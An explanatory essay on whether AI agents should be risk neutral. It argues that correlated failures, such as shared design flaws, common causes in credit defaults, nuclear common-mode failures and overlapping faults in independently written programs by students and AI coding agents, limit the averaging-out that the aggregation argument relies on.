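# Correlated failures across AI deployments and the argument for risk-neutral AI agents

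## Why making many risky choices seems to favour ignoring risk

An AI agent is a program that acts for people with little supervision. It might drive a car, trade shares, or decide whether a patient's symptom is worth waking a nurse for. Most such actions have uncertain results, so the agent's developers must decide, deliberately or not, how much risk it should take. Someone who faces a dangerous choice once in a lifetime may reasonably play safe, but a company whose agent will face the same kind of choice thousands of times seems to have less reason to, since its good and bad luck should cancel out.

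The aggregation argument is that whoever controls many similar risky choices should take the option with the higher expected value each time, because doing so almost certainly gives a better total. This reasoning is much older than AI. Insurers rely on it when they sell thousands of policies, each of which might look like an unattractive gamble on its own. It now has a new use in AI, because a single design decision can determine how a whole fleet of agents will choose in areas where thousands of people used to decide separately.

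### Expected value, risk and independence

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss that pays £300 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of £150.

A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected value alone, so it would choose that coin toss over a certain £100. A risk-averse agent is willing to give up some expected value to reduce the chance of a bad outcome, and may well take the £100. The example comes from *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a 2022 chapter by the philosopher Johanna Thoma that did the most to bring the aggregation argument into the debate about AI design.

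Examples about money are complicated by the fact that an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has plenty. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a seminar talk on the same ideas, Thoma supposes that the usefulness of a sum grows with its square root. Then £100 is worth 10 units and the coin toss only 8.66 on average, so the cautious choice is more useful. The disputed kind of risk aversion is caution about goods that count as much the tenth time as the first. Saving a life is the obvious candidate, which is why so many examples in this debate are about rescues.

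Two outcomes are independent if learning one gives no information about the other. Two coin tosses are independent, but the harvests of two farms in the same valley are not, because a drought that ruins one has probably ruined the other.

### Whom an AI agent chooses for

Thoma starts from the premise that today's artificial agents are not responsible for what they do, so each must act as a proxy for some human. The moral proxy problem is the question of which human. An agent could stand in for its user, or for the kind of person it replaces, such as a driver or a local rescue coordinator. Its choices then need to make sense one at a time, as that person would face them (the individual perspective). Or it could stand in for a designer or regulator, who settles all the agents' choices at once and considers their combined outcome (the developer's perspective).

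Thoma uses a rescue case to show that when risk is involved, a choice that is right for one car, such as swerving left, may not be right for ten thousand.

In Thoma's example, an artificial rescue coordination centre has one team and must choose which of two accidents to send it to. The team will save one person for certain at Accident 1. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Everything else morally relevant is equal. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at Accident 1 and 1.5 at Accident 2, so a risk-neutral centre must send the team to Accident 2. Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1, even with time to reflect, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. To persuade anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. The expected number at Accident 2 is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre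 must still send the team there.

Now suppose a designer must make a single choice that will apply to 100 independent cases like this one. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of its saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The actual probability is only about 0.04%, because the risky policy saves fewer than 100 people only if 33 or fewer of the 100 attempts succeed.

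| Number of independent cases | Saved by the sure policy | Average saved by the risky policy | Standard deviation of the risky policy | Chance that the risky policy saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 4.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 15 | 0.04% |

The average total grows in proportion to n, the number of choices. Variances of independent outcomes add, so the variance of the total also grows in proportion to n. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance, so it grows only in proportion to √n. Going from one rescue to 100 therefore multiplies the average total by 100 and the spread by 10.

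How many choices count as "many" depends on how big the risky policy's average advantage is. In the 34% version, the risky policy gains only 0.02 lives per case, and over 100 independent cases it would still save fewer people than the sure policy about 46% of the time. It would take roughly 55,000 cases to make that gamble as safe as the original one is at 100. This is consistent with Thoma's claim, which is only that the chance of doing worse becomes very small at some point, but reaching that point can take a very large number of cases.

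In the original case, though, insisting on the sure rescue 100 times does look unreasonable, and Thoma concludes that agents acting for a developer should be risk neutral in each choice. In a shorter essay for general readers, she describes the hard choice this leaves designers. If they build in the caution that users would reasonably show, the total outcome will almost certainly be worse. But risk-neutral agents will often save nobody when they could have saved someone for sure. She does not think it obvious which option is right, and allows that the answer may vary with the context. The conflict is sharpest where a choice is rare and grave for the user. Someone who takes the same small gamble every day may have reason to be risk neutral even when considering only their own choices.

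In standard engineering practice, designers write down a measure of how well the agent meets its goals, then program or train it to maximise the expected value of that measure, which makes it risk neutral with respect to that measure. Large language models also seem to be becoming more risk neutral, though not uniformly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as perfect risk neutrality on the paper's scale. Claude Opus 5 stayed more cautious, and even GPT-5.6 became somewhat risk averse when the researchers used dollars and raised the stakes towards $10 million.

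### A version for choices that differ

The rescue case repeats exactly the same choice, which hardly any real agent will do. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, the philosopher Michael Zhao gives a more general argument that doesn't rely on repetition. His main example is a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves none, while the other is certain to save 400. Over 100 independent outbreaks, the risky response has about a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people in total than the safe one. Zhao gives the figure as 2.8%, which counts ties against the risky response.

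He then lets every decision in the series be different. Take two series of gambles, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ. His principle of "long-run preference" holds that a rational agent prefers taking all the As to taking all the Bs if

- the series are long enough,
- all the gambles are independent of one another,
- the series are "well-behaved", and
- each A has a higher expected value than the B it is paired with,

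so long as the agent is not extraordinarily risk averse.

Zhao defines "well-behaved" somewhat loosely. The term mainly excludes a series in which the stakes of one decision far outweigh those of all the others combined, such as a gamble on a million lives in the middle of an ordinary career. Someone who would play safe in that decision might then prefer to play safe throughout, because the other decisions barely affect the total. The term also excludes a series in which the advantage of the As shrinks towards zero while their riskiness does not.

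An agent is "extraordinarily risk averse", in the precise sense used here, if its aversion to losses grows exponentially, or faster, with their size. One such agent would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10. Few people are like that, so the condition excludes almost nobody.

The requirement that the series of choices be long enough may be the more demanding one. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, a reply to these arguments, Hayden Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent who values the total number of cures by its square root prefers the certain cures in any series of up to 2,540 such choices. For a slightly more cautious agent, who uses a logarithm, the limit is about 5,060. Wilkinson also shows that for a series of any length, some stakes are high enough that a moderately risk-averse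 agent will play safe.

Preferring a whole series of risky choices also doesn't by itself justify making any one choice in it. Zhao fills this gap by arguing that people should settle on the best plan for a lifetime of decisions and stick to it, or else follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. Philosophers dispute both ideas. A developer hardly needs either, because a developer chooses the policy for the entire series at once. In this respect, the aggregation argument fits AI design better than ordinary human life.

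### What the argument takes for granted

Both authors state independence openly as an assumption, and neither tries to show that real choices satisfy it.

Thoma uses the independence assumption twice. First, it makes the risky policy very unlikely to do worse than the safe one, and without that a cautious designer would have no reason to give way. Second, it lets her rule out a collective action problem, in which every user would do better, by their own lights, if somebody imposed a common policy. In traffic jams, for example, drivers might gladly accept a coordinated driving style because it makes each of their own journeys quicker. In the rescue case, a common policy doesn't change the odds at any particular accident, so the cautious user gains nothing when others gamble, and the disagreement with the developer is genuine.

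Zhao's formal result requires the bets to be independent. He notes that a hundred bets that all depend on one coin toss are no more attractive than a single bet. For the same reason, he does not extend his argument to uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, since the correct theory is the same for every decision.

Agents running the same program do not necessarily break the assumption that cases are independent, because identical choices can have unrelated outcomes. Thoma rightly lists "the same choice in every case" and "independent cases" as separate suppositions. If 100 rescue centres run the same program and receive the same information, they will all send their teams to Accident 2. But whether the victims survive depends on the wreck, the traffic and the injuries at each place, which may be unrelated.

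*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that share a resource too small for all of them to use at once. If every agent decides independently and at random, with the same probability, their decisions are uncorrelated and overloads occur at a predictable rate. But if the agents reason in similar ways from the same record of past demand, they tend to try to use the resource at the same time. Sharing a policy is harmless when the decisions are independent, so the danger comes from a common cause, a shared condition that moves many outcomes in the same direction. In the rescue centres, a design flaw or a wrong probability estimate could be a common cause. The developer's total might then become much less certain, even though each user's gamble looked the same as before.

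Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, make the aggregation argument for AI agents with a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse to take the bet once but would take it 100 times. Over 100 independent tosses, the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. The authors reason that if automation multiplies the number of such bets, even cautious people may start to act more like maximisers of expected value. But they also note that automated systems are often correlated with one another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this in AI agents, reporting that the failures of two agents were strongly associated in every arrangement tested. The aggregation argument is therefore sound for 100 independent bets, but its force in practice depends on how close real deployments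 come to independence.

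## A hundred rescue decisions with a shared cause

Zhao gives the example of a bet that wins $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Someone who takes it 100 times, on separate tosses, expects to gain $5,000 and has only about a 0.04% chance of losing money overall. But if a single toss settles all 100 bets, they either gain $20,000 or lose $10,000, with the same 50% chance of losing as on one bet.

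This is the same gamble as in Thoma's rescue case, apart from the units. Each attempt at Accident 2 saves either two more people than the certain rescue at Accident 1 or one fewer. If one toss decided all 100 attempts, the risky policy would save either 300 people or nobody, and it would do worse than the sure policy half the time, just as it does for a single rescue. An agent who values the total by its square root would score the sure policy at 10 and the gamble at 8.66, so it would still choose the sure policy. If the attempts were independent, the same agent would score the gamble at about 12.2 and choose it instead.

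Real deployments fall somewhere between 100 separate tosses and one. How much of the averaging out survives depends largely on the correlation between outcomes.

### How correlation limits averaging out

Correlation measures how strongly two outcomes move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent outcomes have a correlation of 0, and outcomes that always match have a correlation of 1. Take n outcomes, each with variance σ², and suppose that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The covariance of each pair is then ρσ². The variance of a total is the sum of the n separate variances and of the covariances, which enter n(n − 1) times because each pair counts in both orders:

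variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ does not change. If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n, as in the original rescue case. If ρ is 1, the variance is σ² however large n is, as in Zhao's single toss. For values of ρ in between, the variance falls towards a floor of ρσ². *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives this floor for AI agents that vote on an answer. If each agent is right with probability p, the variance of the share that are right approaches p(1 − p)ρ, so adding agents does not guarantee a more reliable majority.

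The effective number of choices is the number of independent choices whose average would vary as much as the average of the actual, correlated ones. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive. Survey statisticians have used this formula for decades, because people who live in the same village tend to give similar answers. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for a language model that works through a problem several times and takes a vote. The limit can bite even when ρ is tiny. If ρ is 0.01, a million choices count as no more than 100.

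*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

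The 1/ρ limit assumes that each new choice is as strongly correlated with the existing ones as they are with one another. Suppose that 100 rescue centres lie in 20 valleys, with five in each. Bad weather gives choices in the same valley a correlation of 0.5, while choices in different valleys are independent. The 100 choices then count as about 33 independent ones, and 1,000 choices in 200 such valleys would count as about 333. A local cause therefore slows averaging out but doesn't stop it. There is a limit only if a common cause, such as a flaw in a program that every centre runs, affects a substantial share of the choices however many there are.

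### A rescue system with a hidden flaw

Suppose the developer of the rescue system thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, such as overestimating how long trapped people can survive. If the flaw exists, each attempt at Accident 2 succeeds only 20% of the time. If it doesn't, each attempt succeeds 57.5% of the time. In either case, the attempts are independent.

The chance that any one attempt succeeds is still 50% (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 57.5%), and the expected number of people saved over 100 cases is still 150. But the chance that two attempts both succeed is now 27.25% (0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.575²), compared with 25% for independent attempts. The difference, 0.0225, is the covariance. Dividing it by 0.25, the variance of a single success or failure, gives a correlation of 0.09.

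As a result, 100 choices reduce risk only about as much as 10 independent ones would. The standard deviation of the total rises from 15 lives to 47, and the risky policy's chance of saving fewer than 100 people rises from 0.04% to 20%. The table compares the flawed-system case with the original. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the total as a share of its average.

| Number of cases | Effective number with possible flaw | Spread if independent | Spread with possible flaw | Chance of saving fewer if independent | Chance of saving fewer with possible flaw |
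|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 32% | 43% | 17% | 24% |
| 100 | 10.1 | 10% | 31% | 0.04% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 3% | 30% | almost zero | 20% |

Making many choices instead of one still reduces this spread considerably (the diversification benefit). But most of the reduction comes from the first few dozen choices. After that the spread barely changes, because it can't fall below 30%.

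The chance of doing worse stops at 20% because it depends almost entirely on whether the system is flawed, and the developer's chance of a flaw is 20%. The risky policy beats the sure one only if more than a third of its attempts succeed. If the system is flawed, about 20 attempts in 100 succeed and save about 60 people, and a total below 100 is 99.9% certain. If it is sound, the attempts save about 172 people, and the chance of a total below 100 is less than one in a million. More choices make the result in each case more certain, but they don't change the chance of a flaw.

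This is the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent outcomes approaches its expected value, applied separately to each state of the common cause. Banks face the same problem when they lend to thousands of companies that one recession can hurt. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, analyse models in which the state of the economy sets every borrower's chance of default and, given that state, borrowers default independently. They prove that as a portfolio grows, its average loss approaches a level set by the state of the economy. In such models, the total loss in a bad year grows in proportion to the number of loans, so lending to more companies does not diversify away the risk of a recession. By the same logic, 100,000 risky rescues would save about 60,000 people or about 172,500, depending on the common cause, while the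 sure policy would save 100,000.

The shared cause does not lower the risky policy's expected total, so a risk-neutral developer would still choose it. But the developer can no longer tell a more cautious person that the risky policy is almost certain to do better, as it was in Thoma's original case. Here it has a one-in-five chance of saving about 40 fewer people per 100 cases.

### Why the correlation alone doesn't fix the risk

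Two shared causes can produce the same correlation, and so the same effective number of choices, but very different chances of a bad total. The effective number therefore can't reliably predict that chance. It works fairly well for the flawed system, where treating the 100 choices as 10 independent ones gives 17% and the true figure is 20%.

Suppose all the attempts share a success rate that could be anything from 0 to 100% but is most likely to be near 50%. The beta distribution is a common model for this. If the average rate is 50% and the correlation between attempts is 0.09, the long-run chance of saving fewer people than the sure policy is about 14%. The table also includes two less natural distributions with the same average and, to within rounding, the same correlation.

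| Success rate shared by all attempts | Long-run chance that the risky policy saves fewer |
|---|---|
| 20% with probability 0.2, otherwise 57.5% | 20% |
| Beta distribution around 50% | 14% |
| 35% or 65%, equally likely | 0% |
| 33% with probability 0.44, otherwise 63% | 44% |

When the rate is either 35% or 65%, the risky policy does better on average in both states, so its chance of a worse total falls toward zero as the number of choices grows. That chance is about 19% over 100 cases, 7% over 1,000 and 0.01% over 10,000. If the rate in the bad state is instead 33%, the risky policy does worse in that state, but only by about one life in 100. Both the probability and the size of a loss matter, and the correlation doesn't determine either.

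Frey and McNeil's findings were more reassuring. They compared four smooth distributions for the shared default rate, all with the same average and correlation, and found that the chances of extreme losses diverged only beyond the 99th percentile. They concluded that the choice of distribution matters little in practice once the average and correlation are fixed, although both are hard to estimate. But as Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) point out in *Common Failings*, banks hold enough capital to withstand clusters of defaults at confidence levels such as 99.9%. The distributions diverge at that level, so the choice can still matter even for banks.

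The reassurance also applies poorly to design flaws. The state of an economy varies by degrees, so a smooth distribution describes it reasonably well. A flaw is more often either present or absent, which produces a lump of probability at a low success rate. None of the four smooth curves has such a lump.

### Averaging out around an unknown rate

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a very wide class of cases has the same structure as the flawed rescue system. His theorem concerns successes and failures that are "exchangeable", meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. For example, two successes followed by a failure must be as likely as a failure followed by two successes. This is a natural assumption for a developer who knows of nothing that distinguishes one rescue from another. It is much weaker than independence, since it allows one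 outcome to carry information about the next.

De Finetti showed that any infinite exchangeable sequence of attempts behaves as if someone had drawn a single success rate at random, then made every attempt independently at that rate. The average outcome still converges, but to a rate that nobody knew beforehand.

*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) gives a short argument for this. The proof takes the average of N outcomes, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and raises it to the power k. Multiplying out gives a sum of products of k outcomes each. As N grows, the share of products that use the same attempt more than once shrinks to zero. The rest involve k different attempts, and exchangeability gives each of them the same expected value, the probability that k attempts all succeed. The expected value of every power of the average therefore approaches a limit,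 and because the average lies between 0 and 1, those limits determine its limiting distribution.

The flawed rescue system has a 50% chance of succeeding in one attempt, a 27.25% chance of succeeding in both of two attempts, and about a 15.4% chance of succeeding in all of three. If the attempts were independent, these chances would be 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Someone who knew the probabilities for every number of attempts could work out the two possible success rates and the 20% chance of a flaw.

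The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. Suppose two rescue centres compete for a single helicopter, so that exactly one succeeds. Their outcomes are exchangeable, but they can't be modelled as independent draws with a shared, uncertain success rate. Their correlation is −1, and the total is always one success. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, notes that in general negative correlation reduces the variance of an average, just as positive correlation increases it. An endless exchangeable sequence can't have negative correlation, because the covariance between any two outcomes equals the variance of the shared success rate, which can't be negative.

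Choices are therefore not necessarily correlated just because one model makes them all. If the shared error rate is known, it has no variance and the correlation is zero. A model that errs in exactly 5% of cases, on cases that arrive independently from a stable mix, will make about 500 errors in 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of about 22. If its error rate is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the expected number of errors is still 500, but the actual number will be close to 200 or close to 800. The correlation of only about 0.019 is enough to make the observed error rate vary as much as it would over about 52 independent cases.

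It also matters whether the model faces many cases or the same case many times. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) considers repeated, independent answers from one language model to the same question. These answers are still correlated across a set of questions, because every attempt at a hard question is likely to be wrong. As the number of attempts grows, a vote among them settles on the answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of all questions and a 5% chance on the other half. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen question then count as only about 1.2 independent attempts, while one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen questions counts as 100.

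This kind of correlation depends on what the developer knows. If the developer had confirmed that the rescue system was sound, its attempts would be independent, each with a 57.5% chance of success. They would also be independent if the developer had found the flaw, but each would then have only a 20% chance of saving three people. That is an expected 0.6 lives saved, so Accident 1 would be the better choice even for a risk-neutral agent.

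Early results can supply some of this knowledge. If only two of the first ten attempts succeed, the probability of a flaw rises from 20% to about 83%. The same dependence between outcomes that prevents them from averaging out also makes the flaw detectable. But a developer who settles all 100 choices at once, as in Thoma's example, cannot use that information.

### Where dependence comes from

An unknown success rate is one of four sources of dependence that recur in real deployments:

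- Many choices may share an error rate that nobody knows, because of a design flaw or a wrong estimate.
- An outside shock may hit many of them at once.
- The choices may affect one another.
- A fault may spread from one system to the next.

An outside shock can affect a single day's results in much the same way as a hidden flaw. If a storm grounds helicopters across the country, rescue attempts will fail together even though the software works perfectly. But storms pass, so good and bad days may average out over many years, while a flaw will affect every year's rescues until somebody finds and repairs it.

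The expected total can also change when choices affect one another. Suppose each rescue team has a 50% chance of success when it works alone, but all the teams need the same few hospital beds. If every centre chooses the risky option, the success rate may fall below 50%, and an estimate based on one team working alone would be too high for the whole fleet. Traffic jams, Thoma's example of a collective action problem, are similar in that the overall result depends on the pattern of choices as well as the merits of each.

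A fault can spread to many systems even if it starts in only one. For example, one rescue centre might enter an incorrect road closure in a shared database, and other centres might then send their teams the wrong way. The damage depends on how the centres are connected and how quickly someone notices the error.

These sources are hard to tell apart from the results alone, since all of them can make failures cluster. Corporate defaults offer some of the best evidence, because researchers have decades of records. Das and colleagues describe several of the sources in corporate defaults. Companies suffer from the same economic conditions. One company's collapse can bring down others directly, as with the Penn Central railway in 1970. A collapse can also expose a problem that other companies already had. The failures of Enron and WorldCom revealed accounting irregularities, which gave lenders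 a reason to doubt other companies' accounts.

Das and colleagues tested whether observable shared conditions were enough to explain the clustering. They used records of 2,770 non-financial US companies, with 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004. They used estimates of how each company's default risk changed over time, based on its finances, its share price, interest rates and the stock market. They then divided the period into intervals with the same expected number of defaults. If companies defaulted independently after accounting for these factors, the number of defaults per interval would vary only by chance. The number varied more than chance would predict for every interval size they tested.

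Das and colleagues put the extra, unexplained correlation at 1% to 4%, which is fairly small compared with an earlier study's estimates of total correlation, about 14% between industries and 20% within them. Some of that extra correlation could come from a shared condition missing from the model. Adding industrial production growth weakened the result slightly, but the excess clustering remained.

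Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, went further by allowing for hidden shared conditions as well as observable ones. They still found strong evidence of contagion, in which one company's default directly harms others. After accounting for contagion and both kinds of shared condition, they found no significant clustering left to explain.

Kohli's test of the nine AI judges faced a similar problem, since the models might have erred together simply because some sentence pairs were hard. Kohli therefore estimated how accurate a panel of independent judges would be, allowing for how much human annotators disagreed about each pair. The estimate was about 94%, but the real panel was right only 72% of the time, and shared difficulty explained less than 7% of the gap. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what language models find hard,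 so some of the remaining gap may still reflect difficulty that people don't notice, though anyone relying on the panel faces correlated errors either way.

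## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced correlated failure long before AI because they rely on backups. A reactor may have two emergency cooling pumps, on the reasoning that both will rarely fail at once. Like the aggregation argument, this reasoning depends on independence. In a common-mode failure, several supposedly separate components fail in the same way and from the same cause, such as a design fault that both pumps share or a maintenance mistake that a technician repeats on each. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a US reactor safety study of 1975.

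Software makes the problem worse, because copies of one program share every fault. One remedy is to have different people, or different AI models, write separate programs for the same job. Researchers have tested this remedy since the 1980s and repeated the best-known test with AI agents in 2026.

### Two pumps and the beta factor

Suppose that each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on the same demand once in a million. The beta-factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in a handbook for its risk analysts, splits each pump's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the pumps together, and the rest affect one pump only. If Q is the chance that a given pump fails, then

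chance that both fail = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If β is 5%, shared causes disable both pumps 50 times in a million demands, and coincidence adds about one more. Both pumps therefore fail together about fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third pump would hardly help, because it would cut the chance of losing every pump only from 51 in a million to 50. If failures were independent, it would cut that chance from one in a million to one in a billion.

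When failures are rare, β is almost equal to the correlation between the two pumps' failures. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 rescue choices would still average out as well as about 17 independent ones, which is enough to be useful. But the same correlation ruins a backup, because a backup is valuable only if both pumps rarely fail together.

The beta-factor model is crude because a shared cause may disable only two pumps out of three. The NRC's plant models refine it with a separate probability for each number of failures. Its analysts look for components that share a design, a manufacturer, maintenance practices or an environment. Separating components weakens these links. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Using different types of pump doesn't always prevent common-cause failures.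 At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence problem

In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and accepts the majority's answer. The method's promised reliability depended on the programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson were the first to test this assumption rigorously, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

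Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

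Each program was very reliable on its own: six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing the old experiment with its recent successor. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such input would be expected under independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

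About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. This mistake caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37 of those.

The students' backgrounds don't seem to explain the overlap. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. The study had drawn the fairly modest conclusion that N-version programming may still work, but that a calculation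 assuming independence can overstate its reliability.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

The best explanation had appeared a year earlier. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on a given input. If a developer picks two of those programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

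chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the average, and the variance is the amount added to it. The mathematics is the same as for the flawed rescue system, with the difficulty of the input in place of the hidden flaw. Programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications.

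Even a small variance has a large effect when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, at most one program in ten fails on any of the others, and the average failure rate is 0.0002. The correlation between two programs' failures is only about 0.03, but a majority vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. To bring the failure rate below one in a billion, a developer would need 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

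If more than half of all possible programs would fail on an input, a larger voting panel is more likely than a smaller one to get it wrong. As programs are added, the system's failure rate can't settle below the share of inputs that are this hard.

Writing programs by different methods can reduce the overlap in their failures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model to pairs of programs from different development processes. The excess then depends on the covariance between the two processes' difficulties, which can be negative. For example, if one coin has a 40% chance of landing tails and another has a 60% chance, and these chances swap under a second, equally likely condition, both land tails 24% of the time, compared with 25% for independent fair coins. Programs from two processes could therefore fail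 together less often than independent ones if the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other.

### The experiment repeated with AI agents

N-version programming was expensive because each extra version needed another team. AI has made extra versions cheap, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models running in five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. They asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Twelve of the others never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave wrong answers.

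The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. The table compares the results with those of 1986. Its last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
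| Expected number of such inputs under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| If one program fails, chance that another does too | 1.8% | 15% |

The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, but their programs' failures overlapped much more. The figures from Ron and colleagues imply that the same 18 AI programs failed on 419 inputs, and that a single pair of other programs accounts for the remaining 10 inputs with joint failures. If a randomly chosen AI program fails on an input, the chance that a second one also fails is about 15%, compared with about 0.04% under independence. The number of inputs with joint failures doesn't reflect the size of this overlap, because it counts an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 18 do. By that measure, the AI programs look less correlated than the students' programs, with a total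 about 3.7 times what independence would give, compared with about ten times in 1986.

The cluster of joint failures appeared in each programming language. If failures were independent, about 24 inputs would produce joint failures among the Python programs, about five among the Rust programs and about three among the Pascal programs. The actual number was 419 in each language. Programs from different agent systems also failed on the same inputs, although none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests ever failed.

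Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to a geometry mistake. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test uses the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90°, but the circumcircle can be much larger if the points lie nearly in a line. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the minimum enclosing circle has radius 5 and the circumcircle has radius 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

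This fault was also easy to miss. It affected only 419 inputs in a million, so a program that contained it had about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is plausible for one smaller fault, because the specification left open which of two equivalent angles to compare, and the rounding tolerance made the choice matter. It is less convincing for the circle mistake, because the requirement that points fit inside a circle is clear enough. Knight and Leveson also judged that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from an ambiguous or deficient specification. A clearer specification would probably have prevented some of the joint failures, but not the main cluster.

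### What majority voting removes

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group decide by majority vote. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers conclude that N-version programming with AI agents is useful even though the failures are correlated.

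The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one program accounts for 56% of all the single-program failures. Almost any vote would neutralise such an outlier, and so would better testing. Without that program, voting lowers the average only from 173 to 123.

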